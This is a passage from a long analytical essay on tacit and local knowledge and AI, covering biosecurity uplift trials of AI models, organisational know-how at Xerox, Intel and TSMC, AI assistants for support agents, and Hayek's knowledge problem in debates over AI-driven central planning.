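The Boston trial supports their estimates for the simplest skills. Half the internet group had passed the test of measuring tiny volumes after about three days, and half the model group after two. Growing cells took longer. Half the internet group had succeeded after about 45 days and half the model group after 31, which fits the estimate of "weeks to months" for people with no teacher.

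The other results are less favourable to their argument. Most participants failed each of the last three tasks, and about 94% did not complete the core sequence, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials. In a real project, someone would also have to obtain these and make the separate steps work together. Students who earn degrees or enter competitions usually have teachers, so their numbers show that people can learn these skills with instruction, which is easier than learning them alone. The participants had only 156 hours, though, or roughly four weeks of full-time work, so the trial can't refute a claim about what people learn in several months.

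Average success rates also obscure the most capable novices, who matter most for security. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing virus. If those successes had been unrelated, about 2% would have managed both. At least 6.6% did, because five of the 76 participants completed all the core tasks. Some people were much better at this than others, and a few needed neither a teacher nor a model. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at growing cells. Jia and colleagues are right that inexperience will not stop everyone, but the trial used safe materials, so its results cannot establish how many of these people could make something dangerous.

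Their ranking also helps explain why models do so well on the virology test and helped so little in Boston. The test requires the kind of judgement that takes people years to acquire, but its questions already describe each problem in words. A beginner at the bench has to notice the problem and describe it before a model can help. Someone who already has the basic skills could do that, and may therefore gain more from a model than a novice does. The specialists in the state weapons programmes that failed had such skills, so results for skilled people matter as well as results for beginners.

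### Experts with models

Most evidence on experts comes from AI companies, which have asked experts to write plans but not to carry them out. In a 2024 OpenAI study, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score of plans by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having biologists with doctoral-level training use it to write a detailed virology procedure. Their plans earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for people who had only the internet. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report, plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures (errors serious enough to make the work fail), compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced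 a complete procedure. Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, which suggests that such trials are too noisy to rank models precisely.

Mythos Preview alone scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average of about 22%. That score makes the people's incomplete plans more striking, though there are many more ways to make a mistake in a long procedure than in a question with a list of possible answers.

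Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This does not contradict the Boston trial, because it concerns a much newer model and people who may already have some training. However, it is the company's judgement, which cannot replace a study that observes those people at work.

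*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from the same month, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Boston trial with 2026 models, or to have run a comparable trial of experts at the bench. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explains part of the reason in an essay for METR, which tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials, and wants a new one every six months.

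The results therefore describe models that were several generations old by December 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer of the sequence and reagent mistakes that held people back in assembling DNA. It is harder to predict how much they would help with tasks that depend on a beginner's hands and eyes. A new trial might also need a group that leaves some of the handling to a robot, since in *LabApprentice* (2026) Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot.

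## What do organisations know that their documents do not say?

The beginners in the Boston trial worked alone, but most skilled work depends on what other people are doing. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of firms on this fact in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In its chapter *Skills* and the one after it, they argue that a firm's abilities lie mainly in its routines, the regular patterns of activity its members carry out together. A routine can work well even if nobody in the firm understands all of it.

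A crane operator has to know which hand signal means "down a little more", and a colleague on the ground has to know when to give it. Neither piece of knowledge is useful without the other. Many signals involve no words or gestures. When a half-built car reaches a work station, only someone who has learned the job knows from its arrival which parts to fit. Even written instructions can mislead an outsider, since "promptly" or "too hot" may have a particular meaning in one plant.

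Nelson and Winter conclude that firms remember mostly by doing. As long as all the staff keep doing their own jobs, nobody has to describe how the firm works. They add that a full description can't exist, because people can't fully describe their own skills. But some of their examples are things an employee could write down in a few minutes, such as the first names of important customers or what to do when a certain machine starts to vibrate. Only one employee may know these things, and that person may leave before anyone thinks to ask.

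Tsoukas (1996) argues in *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System* that nobody can fully specify in advance which practical knowledge will matter, or when and where. If so, even perfectly articulate staff could not write a complete manual, for much the same reason that Dreyfus's racegoer could not list every fact that might decide a race.

### Stories about photocopiers

In the 1980s Xerox had an anthropologist, Julian Orr, study the technicians who repaired its large office copiers. He took their training course and then watched them at work. Brand retells Orr's findings in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Xerox had issued manuals that set out which test to do and, depending on the result, which page to turn to next. The engineers who designed the copiers had written the manuals, which contained nothing that technicians had learned since.

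Technicians filled the gaps by telling each other stories, often over meals. One story concerned the dicorotrons, four parts that control the electric fields used in copying. A short circuit in a dicorotron used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox improved the board so that it survived, but the copier then shut down and displayed the error code E053. The manual's advice for E053 was to replace other components, which did not help. If a technician kept running the copier until it failed, however, a second code, F066, would occasionally appear, and the advice for that code led to the dicorotrons. Two technicians had spent four hours finding this out, and colleagues who heard the story could avoid repeating that work.

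Anyone could have written this down once the two technicians had worked it out, but the manual's writers could not have known it, because the upgrade created the problem. Technicians also used evidence that the manual did not mention. One began a visit by looking through the bad copies customers had thrown in the wastepaper bin, and worked out that the fault was not the one they had reported.

In 1991 researchers at Xerox showed some technicians an expert system for diagnosing faults. The technicians called it ingenious but said it covered only faults that everybody could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database in which technicians themselves recorded problems, their causes and solutions. Experienced colleagues checked every tip. In a French trial, 40 technicians used an early version while 40 similar ones did without. After two months, the first group was spending about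 10% less on parts and 10% less time on repairs. The trial was small, and Brand describes the groups as matched rather than random. However, Xerox France reported better results than the rest of Europe after giving Eureka to all 1,300 of its technicians. Xerox eventually extended it to 25,000 technicians worldwide.

Eureka is a successful example of codification, which means turning unwritten knowledge into a form that people can store, copy and use elsewhere. But it captured much less of what technicians knew about handling customers, which was a serious omission because customers' mistakes caused about half the faults.

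### Sticky information and the four conversions

In 1994 the economist Eric von Hippel introduced the term "sticky information" and defined stickiness as the extra cost of getting a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the recipient as well as the information. An electrician can use a wiring diagram as it is, but someone who can't read one may need weeks of lessons first. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a great deal of it, or because its owner charges for it.

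Von Hippel argued that when information is too costly to move, people move the problem-solving to where the information is. Makers of custom computer chips, for instance, understood manufacturing, while their customers understood what each chip had to do. Explaining every requirement to the makers was slow, so the makers put the relevant facts about manufacturing into software that customers used to design the chips themselves. A company using AI has the same choice. It can try to put its knowledge into documents for a model, or let the model work where the knowledge already is, with access to its staff and records.

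Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi were more interested in how knowledge changes form. Their book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), which made the bread-machine story famous, describes four conversions between tacit and explicit knowledge.

| Conversion | What happens | In the bread-machine story |
|---|---|---|
| Socialisation | One person picks up another's tacit knowledge | An engineer works beside the baker |
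| Externalisation | Someone puts tacit knowledge into words | She describes his movement as a "twisting stretch" |
| Combination | People join pieces of explicit knowledge together | The team works out a design that imitates the movement |
| Internalisation | People turn explicit knowledge into skill by using it | The team develops a feel for what such machines can do |

Nonaka and Takeuchi thought companies create knowledge by repeating this cycle. Critics, including Gourlay, mainly object to externalisation. The phrase "twisting stretch" points to one part of what the baker does, but someone who reads it still can't bake, and the baker's skill is as tacit as before. On this view, the engineer produced a new and much smaller piece of explicit knowledge rather than converting tacit knowledge. This is a good objection to the theory, but it leaves open how useful such pieces can be to a company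 or an AI system.

### Copying a chip factory

Trying to copy a factory shows how much a company's documents leave out. Polanyi saw a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working in Germany. Nelson and Winter cite this case against the common assumption in economics that a firm can double its output simply by building an identical plant. They think a firm can copy a plant fairly well if it uses the old one as a template. Newcomers learn each job beside the person who does it, or that person moves to the new plant and leaves a trained successor behind. A few experienced people can make a large difference at the new plant, and the old one can usually spare them.

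Computer chips are a demanding case because making one takes hundreds of steps. Suppose there are 500, and each ruins one chip in a thousand. The yield, which is the share of chips that work, is then

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

If each step ruins two in a thousand, the yield falls to about 37%. Differences too small to notice at any one step can therefore determine whether a factory makes money.

In the 1980s, engineers at Intel's factories adjusted and improved new processes as they installed them, and yields suffered. Intel responded with a method it calls "Copy Exactly!", which its engineer Chris McDonald described in 1998. The new factory copies everything that might affect the process, down to fine details of the equipment, unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Engineers then compare measurements from the two sites, from the settings of each machine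 to the performance of the finished chips, and track down any difference.

The method works without anyone knowing which details matter, so it might have helped the makers of Fogbank. But engineers at one site can't adopt a better idea unless every other site adopts it too.

In 2023 the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC postponed production at its first advanced factory in Arizona from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled in installing its equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. In October 2024 a TSMC executive said, according to Bloomberg, that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. The know-how could evidently be transferred, though TSMC moved people along with it. A lack of know-how doesn't fully explain the delay, since the company was also building in a country with different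 contractors, unions and regulations.

Someone who had read every public paper on chips would still lack most of what a team like Intel's copies. But much of this is settings and measurements that the company has recorded and keeps private, rather than tacit knowledge.

### What a model learned from customer support

Companies have other records of people at work, including millions of conversations between customers and support staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. An early version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Agents with the assistant resolved about 14%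 more problems per hour, as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also reports. The gain was 15% in the version published in 2025.

New and less skilled agents gained 34%, by the early estimate, while the most skilled gained little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

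Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. Its developers had trained it on past chats, labelled with how each one turned out and whether a top performer had handled it. After the assistant arrived, less skilled agents began to word their messages more like skilled ones. Agents who followed its suggestions more closely improved more. During outages, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. This is good evidence that they learned from the assistant, but it is less conclusive about where the advice came from, because the assistant also pointed agents to technical documents, which would help beginners most even if it had picked up nothing from top performers.

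A later trial distinguished how support agents handle a conversation from what the conversation achieves. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the online retailer Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 support agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats.

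Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat instead of none would raise ratings by about 0.18. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats overall.

The weakest agents gained most here too. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents were handling several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that already suited them. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the trial doesn't show how the assistant would affect veterans. The results do suggest that good agents knew how to manage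 several conversations at once, and that suggested replies didn't replace that skill.

### Watching experts instead of asking them

Both assistants learned from what people did, without anyone having to explain it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could also put such knowledge into words. They used real online conversations in which a pupil aged roughly six to eleven made a mistake in mathematics. For each mistake, they had an inexperienced tutor's reply and one that an expert teacher wrote later. Earlier researchers had interviewed four experts and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to write its own guide to how the experts thought.

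They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of several guides or no guide, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o rated both their replies and the experts' replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

| Guide given to the beginners | Experts' average lead over them |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
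| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations | −0.09 |

With the last guide, the beginners scored about as well as the experts. Its half-point advantage over the interview-based guide is unlikely to be chance. The advantage depended on the examples, because the guide GPT-4o wrote without them was no better than the experts' guide.

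The paper's title overstates this result, though. Nearly all the advantage was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but the interview-based guide listed it among about ten possible strategies, where a beginner could easily miss it. So at least part of the improvement came from a clearer guide rather than from knowledge the experts could not state.

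A separate comparison supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, its overall scores were statistically indistinguishable whether it used its own guide or general advice on correcting students from two university web pages. Replies written with its guide scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness, which is better evidence that it had learned something specific about teaching mathematics. Eight people with tutoring experience checked a sample of the ratings. Their overall scores agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71), but their usefulness scores agreed less well (0.54). No pupil saw any of the new replies, so nobody knows whether the guide would help children learn.

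### An agent that goes round asking

Where no record of the work exists, a model can question the staff. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an AI agent to find out what the columns of a company database meant. The agent starts by asking a junior employee a question, then updates its description of the database and critiques the result. Next, it decides whether to ask the same person more or try someone else. If an employee mentions a colleague who might know, the agent asks that colleague next.

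The companies were imaginary, and language models played all the employees. In each company, one employee began with all the facts, which then spread to others like a disease. The rate at which people passed a fact on fell over time as

β(t) = β₀e^(−γt),

where β₀ is the starting rate and γ sets how quickly it falls. Most employees therefore knew a few facts or none.

In 820 of 864 simulations (94.9%), the agent's final description mentioned every column, which was enough to count as complete even if it explained the columns poorly. The agent often did this without meeting the one employee who knew everything, whom it reached in only 14% of companies with 200 staff. But in companies of that size it needed about 36 conversations on average, compared with nine in companies of 20.

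The simulations are a reasonable test of whether an agent can find scattered facts, but they can't test whether it can draw out tacit knowledge, because a language model wrote down every fact beforehand and the simulated employees only had to repeat their share. Zuin and colleagues report, without giving figures, that early results with real employees at their company, Kunumi, indicate better documentation.

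### Why staff may keep quiet

Simulated employees also have no jobs to lose. In Nelson and Winter's account, a firm's routines are partly a truce between people with different interests, including managers and staff who disagree about how hard the staff should work. Some employees don't want to reveal how easy their job is or which shortcuts they take. Others may prefer not to train a successor well.

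Xerox's technicians told their managers little for similar reasons. Company policy was that good service meant following the manual, so one technician kept a clean copy to show inspectors and a private sheet of tips for actual repairs. Another phoned in an idea for installing a machine, later saw it in a bulletin credited to the person who had taken the call, and never sent in another. When some technicians got two-way radios for helping one another with repairs, they insisted that managers not listen in. The radios worked so well that headquarters concluded it could employ fewer technicians, which would have confirmed the fears of anyone who had kept a trick to themselves.

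Chat records let a company collect know-how without asking for it. The best support agents supply the most valuable examples but benefit least from the assistant trained on them, which also shrinks their advantage over colleagues. They can't hide what they type, but they have less reason to work out new solutions or explain them.

Whether people share what they know depends on what they expect to happen when they do. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design Eureka refused, fearing that payment would encourage quantity over quality. They asked to have their names on the tips instead. A Canadian technician who had written especially good tips received a standing ovation from his colleagues. Even so, only about a fifth of the French technicians contributed in the first year. AI developers, by contrast, often pay experts to build training tasks.

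### What a record of work leaves out

A record covers only some of the work, although recording everything would avoid the need for people's cooperation. Alibaba's agents sometimes had to contact a seller or get a solution approved through another system, which a chat transcript may show only as a long pause. A transcript of a copier repair would not include the bad copies in the bin unless the technician mentioned them. Cameras and records from other systems could fill some of these gaps.

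Recordings of work would not help with things that staff know how to do but haven't needed to do. Nelson and Winter point out that workers use only a small fraction of their skills when everything runs normally. A year of recordings from a well-run plant may therefore contain very little about how its staff would handle a fire, a failed supplier or a fault that last occurred ten years ago.

Records also show what people did more clearly than why. Cho and colleagues had a beginner's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, so GPT-4o could identify what the expert did differently. Ordinary records seldom contain such pairs, because only one person answers each customer. A model has to compare different people dealing with different problems, and it may attribute a success to a skilled agent's wording when the cause was an easier case.

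Someone also has to decide which recorded examples were good. If Alibaba trained an assistant to imitate the chats that customers rated highly, the assistant might learn to please customers without solving their problems. The three-day return rate is a better guide, but it can also mislead, because customers who give up don't come back either.

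## Can one system hold the local knowledge that runs an economy?

What a copier technician learns about one error code is useful only where people use that copier. An economy depends on countless facts of this kind. For a century, beginning with the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued about whether a single authority could run an economy without leaving decisions to the people who know these facts.

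Ludwig von Mises started the debate over central planning in 1920. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one needs to know how valuable the steel and cement would be in other uses. In a market, prices roughly reflect that value, because other buyers are bidding for both materials. Mises argued that if the state owned every steelworks and cement plant, no genuine prices for their products would form, and the planner could not tell which bridge cost society more.

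In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for steel, raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Lange later said that an electronic computer could solve the market's equations in less than half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for planning the whole Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the cost. Chile's socialist government tried something similar with telex machines in 1971, and the coup of 1973 ended it.

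### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind could ever have all the facts relevant to planning an economy. If one did, he accepted, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. A panel of experts might hold most scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper may earn a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent's knowledge is almost entirely of short-lived opportunities.

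Hayek thought official statistics could not convey such facts, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may affect what someone should do. A central planner would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

People with local knowledge know little about the rest of the world, but Hayek thought prices make up for this. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and a manufacturer who has heard nothing about the cause uses less tin or switches to another material. Demand for that material then rises, and so does its price, so its users economise too. Thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction, although only a handful know what happened.

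A price therefore reduces many facts to one number. Hayek considered this loss of detail an advantage, since most users of tin don't need it. But some users do, such as a manufacturer who is deciding whether to build a factory that needs no tin and wants to know whether the mine has closed for a month or for good.

Hayek added that economic problems arise only from change. If nothing ever changed, a planner could gather the facts once, however slowly, and keep to the same plan.

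### Computation, transmission and discovery

Readers have found three different objections to planning in Hayek's work, and AI affects them differently. One is that an economy is too complicated for anyone to compute a good plan. To make steel, people need coal, and to mine coal they need steel. Economists describe these links with a table, A, of how much of each product every industry uses to make one unit of its own. If *d* is what consumers want and *x* is total output, then

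x = Ax + d.

A computer that has A and *d* can easily find *x*. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) argues that modern algorithms have made the computational objection weaker than its popularisers think. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a refinery, remain harder, but markets don't find perfect solutions to these either.

The harder part is getting A and *d*. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner's average loss, a combined score for failures such as shortages and pollution, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. But the program gave the planner the table of what each industry needed, and the simulated firms did not use it. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero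 therefore warns against treating the result as evidence that planning works better. Hayek had complained in 1945 that economists who take all the facts as given "assume the problem away".

The objection from transmission is that the facts are spread across millions of heads, and moving them to the centre costs too much or takes too long. People may also lie. A factory manager who expects the planners to raise next year's target has a reason to understate what the factory can make. Ova thinks no improvement in computing would remove this difficulty. An AI planner could check reports against deliveries or electricity use and catch some lies, but it could not easily tell what the factory might have produced if its manager had tried harder.

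Hayek developed the objection from discovery in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that competition brings out facts that nobody would otherwise know, and compared it to a race, which would be pointless if everyone already knew the winner. The economist Lynne Kiesling gives an example in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*. A person may not know what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they reach a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day. If some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people choose, a better survey or a faster network will not collect it.

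Hayek admitted that this objection is hard to test, because an observer would have to know the facts beforehand to measure how well competition discovers them. He thought one could only compare societies that relied on competition with those that did not. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) adds that if the results of innovation are unpredictable, nobody can assume they will be good for society.

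### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the objections from computation and transmission, and they use a model of a firm to work out what follows. In one example, they consider whether a café chain's headquarters or its two local managers should own the cafés.

Ownership matters because a contract can't cover everything. A manager has to put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes before anyone knows how much money this will bring in, and the parties bargain over the proceeds afterwards. People who expect a small share make less effort. A manager who owns the café can bargain for a larger share, because they could run it alone if the talks failed.

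The model has two main quantities. The gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. The manager's autonomy, α, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could still get without headquarters. If λ is 2, coordination doubles the value of extra effort, and if α is 0.2, a manager working alone gets a fifth of what the same effort would yield with headquarters.

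Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each party receives the average of what its arrival adds, taken over the six orders in which headquarters and the two managers could arrive. In three of these orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and can only work alone, since the model rules out deals between the managers without headquarters. In two, the manager arrives last and completes the group. In the remaining one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. The manager's average return on extra effort is therefore one half of what the effort adds when the manager works alone, plus one third of what it adds in the full group, plus one sixth of what it adds in a pair with headquarters.

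The full group has the same resources whoever owns them, so that part cancels out of the comparison. Let *v* be what extra effort is worth to a manager and headquarters running a single café. If the managers own the cafés, the rest of a manager's return is (1/6 + α/2)*v*. If headquarters owns both, a manager alone has nothing to work with, but the pair can use both cafés, so the rest is (λ/6)*v*. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

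λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2,

which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α = 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so coordination has to make extra effort more than 60% more valuable.

This condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. Headquarters also makes an effort, for example by improving the supply chain, and owning the cafés always gives it a stronger incentive to do so. Above the threshold, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives. Below it, managers have a weaker incentive, but the extra effort from headquarters may still be worth more than the effort managers withhold.

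The result changes if the managers cannot pass on their knowledge. In the model, a café is then useless without its own manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. Headquarters and one manager can run only one café even if they have two between them, so λ drops out of the comparison. This table gives the part of a manager's return that depends on ownership, as a share of *v*, for α = 0.2 and λ = 2.

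| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Managers cannot pass on their knowledge | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| AI lets headquarters have the knowledge too | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In the top row, local ownership is better for any λ, because headquarters has the same incentive whether or not it owns the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this to be Hayek's case. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

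They treat computation separately. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, then central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)),

provided the cafés are alike. For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50, but only 1.2 if it can handle them all. AI systems that read more and reason faster raise *K*, which lowers the bar.

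### What the model leaves out

Discovery hardly appears in this model. The managers can learn about local tastes, but everyone knows in advance how much their learning will be worth. The model has no rival chain, and nobody in it comes up with a kind of café that customers did not know they wanted. The model also covers only part of the transmission objection, because in it headquarters can own a manager's knowledge once AI can codify it, and the manager cannot withhold that knowledge or mislead headquarters.

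*Hivemind* (2026) proposes a system for sharing what employees' AI assistants record. A central server would keep knowledge available when the employee who supplied it was asleep or on holiday, but it might also discourage employees from contributing. The design is therefore federated, which means that it does not depend on one central store. Its designers have built a prototype but have not measured whether companies benefit.

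Someone also has to keep learning local facts as they change. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled this learning in a February 2026 working paper, described in Neosimbionte's *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everybody knows. If AI advice becomes accurate enough, they may stop making the effort, and shared knowledge suffers. A café manager who follows instructions from headquarters has little reason to find out why customers have started going elsewhere.

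### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Some of these changes began long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of its founders said managers were there to execute the plan, "not to plan".

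Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so staff there could see the sales of each item in each store. By 1991 a central system was generating restocking orders for individual stores. Hayek's point about statistics is somewhat weaker here, because a database can keep a separate record for every item in every shop. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

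The trends fit the predictions, but other causes could explain them, including cheaper transport and investors buying and merging small firms. The trends also took place within a market. Walmart could adjust its orders to prices that its suppliers and competitors had helped to set, whereas an authority running the whole economy would have no such prices.

### Which way the knowledge moves

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could have the opposite effect in the café example. A franchise often keeps the knowledge that is hardest to acquire at headquarters, in departments such as marketing and supply, and gives its local managers a manual of standard procedures. If AI makes the headquarters' skills easy to copy, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain.

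Goldfarb also points out that coordination does not require central decisions. Online platforms such as Shopify provide tools for payments and delivery, while thousands of sellers decide what to stock. AI has so far spread quickly, with 40% of American adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024. Goldfarb finds no reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper to expect powerful AI to remain in a few hands.

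Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but think the centre would keep its advantage wherever λ is high and α is low. The outcome therefore depends largely on λ and α, which nobody has measured for AI. Access to a good AI model may also raise α by making managers more capable on their own, which would raise the threshold for central ownership. For example, if α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. The economic model can thus support Goldfarb's conclusion as well as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's.

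There may be other reasons to keep decisions local, even in an economy run entirely by AI. Signals take time to travel and connections fail, so a Mars rover has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. But it isn't clear that AI agents trading with one another would set prices and allocate goods well. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers call out offers, using language models in place of people. The models' markets approached the efficient price more slowly than human markets, or never reached it, and so allocated goods less well. Results varied widely between models, so later ones may do better.

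### Who controls the planner

Acemoglu had raised a different worry in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He called AI socialism a superficial answer to Hayek, who was concerned with creating information as well as using it. He also argued that even a planner that could match the market's calculations would have dangerous power. He holds that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but used it to extract grain. If so, better information at the centre might have made things worse.

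Acemoglu also thought that AI threatened decentralisation inside market economies. If a few companies' models supply most people's information, the dispersed judgement that Hayek valued may shrink even if no government plans the economy. Acemoglu suggested that keeping decisions dispersed might now take more regulation, although people had long used Hayek's work to argue for less.

When Acemoglu described Hayek's critique as computational in a thread, Kiesling objected that no computer can overcome people's lack of direct access to each other's minds. That is true, but a planner may not need such access. A shop can use sales on similar days to predict how many cans of sparkling water it will sell on a hot afternoon, even if no customer could have told it the number.

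Those sales figures exist because customers were choosing what to buy. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the economics blogger Streetwise Professor's August 2026 reply to a *Financial Times* column in favour of AI planning, argues that a planner who allocated everything would stop the transactions that AI was supposed to learn from. This is a strong objection to rationing by computer, but a weaker one to Lange's proposal, which would have let consumers go on choosing. A board like his would still see what people bought in shops, but it would lose the bids of firms competing for steel, machines and land, which is the problem Mises raised.

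### A loan and a Walkman

Cosmos Institute, which promotes what it calls AI for human flourishing, thinks there is some knowledge a central system could not have. In one of its two examples, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, but could not list all the cues. Someone could record such meetings and train a model on them, but they would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out a cue such as the handshake.

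The point about recording is a good one and applies to any dataset. But Cosmos Institute also claims that only someone embedded in the situation, who feels what is at stake, can recognise when familiar categories no longer fit. It concedes that driving was once a standard example of tacit knowledge and that cars now drive themselves. It offers no test of its claim, though a bank could compare the manager's hunches with a model's predictions by checking which borrowers repaid, at least among those who got their extensions.

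The other example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, and most of the company opposed the idea. Co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he launched the player anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people began to want one partly because it existed.

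But Morita's hunch came from an observation, and an AI system with enough video of beaches might have made the same one. Neither could have known that the product would sell until somebody sold it. The need for discovery therefore limits human entrepreneurs as much as machines, and it is more a reason for every planner to experiment than a gap in what AI knows. Morita was also one of the people in charge, not a junior employee with local knowledge, and he overruled his staff.

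A stronger argument for competition is that it doesn't depend on one person being right. If Sony had turned the idea down, another company could have tried it with its own money. A single system running an economy could set aside resources for experiments it expected to fail, but it would still decide which ones to run and when to stop them, so a blind spot in its judgement might affect them all.

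### How quickly local facts expire

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, attracted press attention with *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay that cites Hayek in support of the company's approach to AI. The essay says that most AI is trained in a few places "and then frozen", while shopkeepers and chefs keep revising what they know. It concludes that AI should be as widely distributed as that knowledge, with each organisation training its own models. On the economics blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2026) quoted a passage from the essay with approval and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could.

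Both sides of this debate have commercial ties, though these don't make their arguments wrong. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models, and the essay says openly that the company benefits when customers use what sets them apart. On the opposing side, the slides for a 2025 talk by Hitzig and Brynjolfsson list OpenAI as Hitzig's employer.

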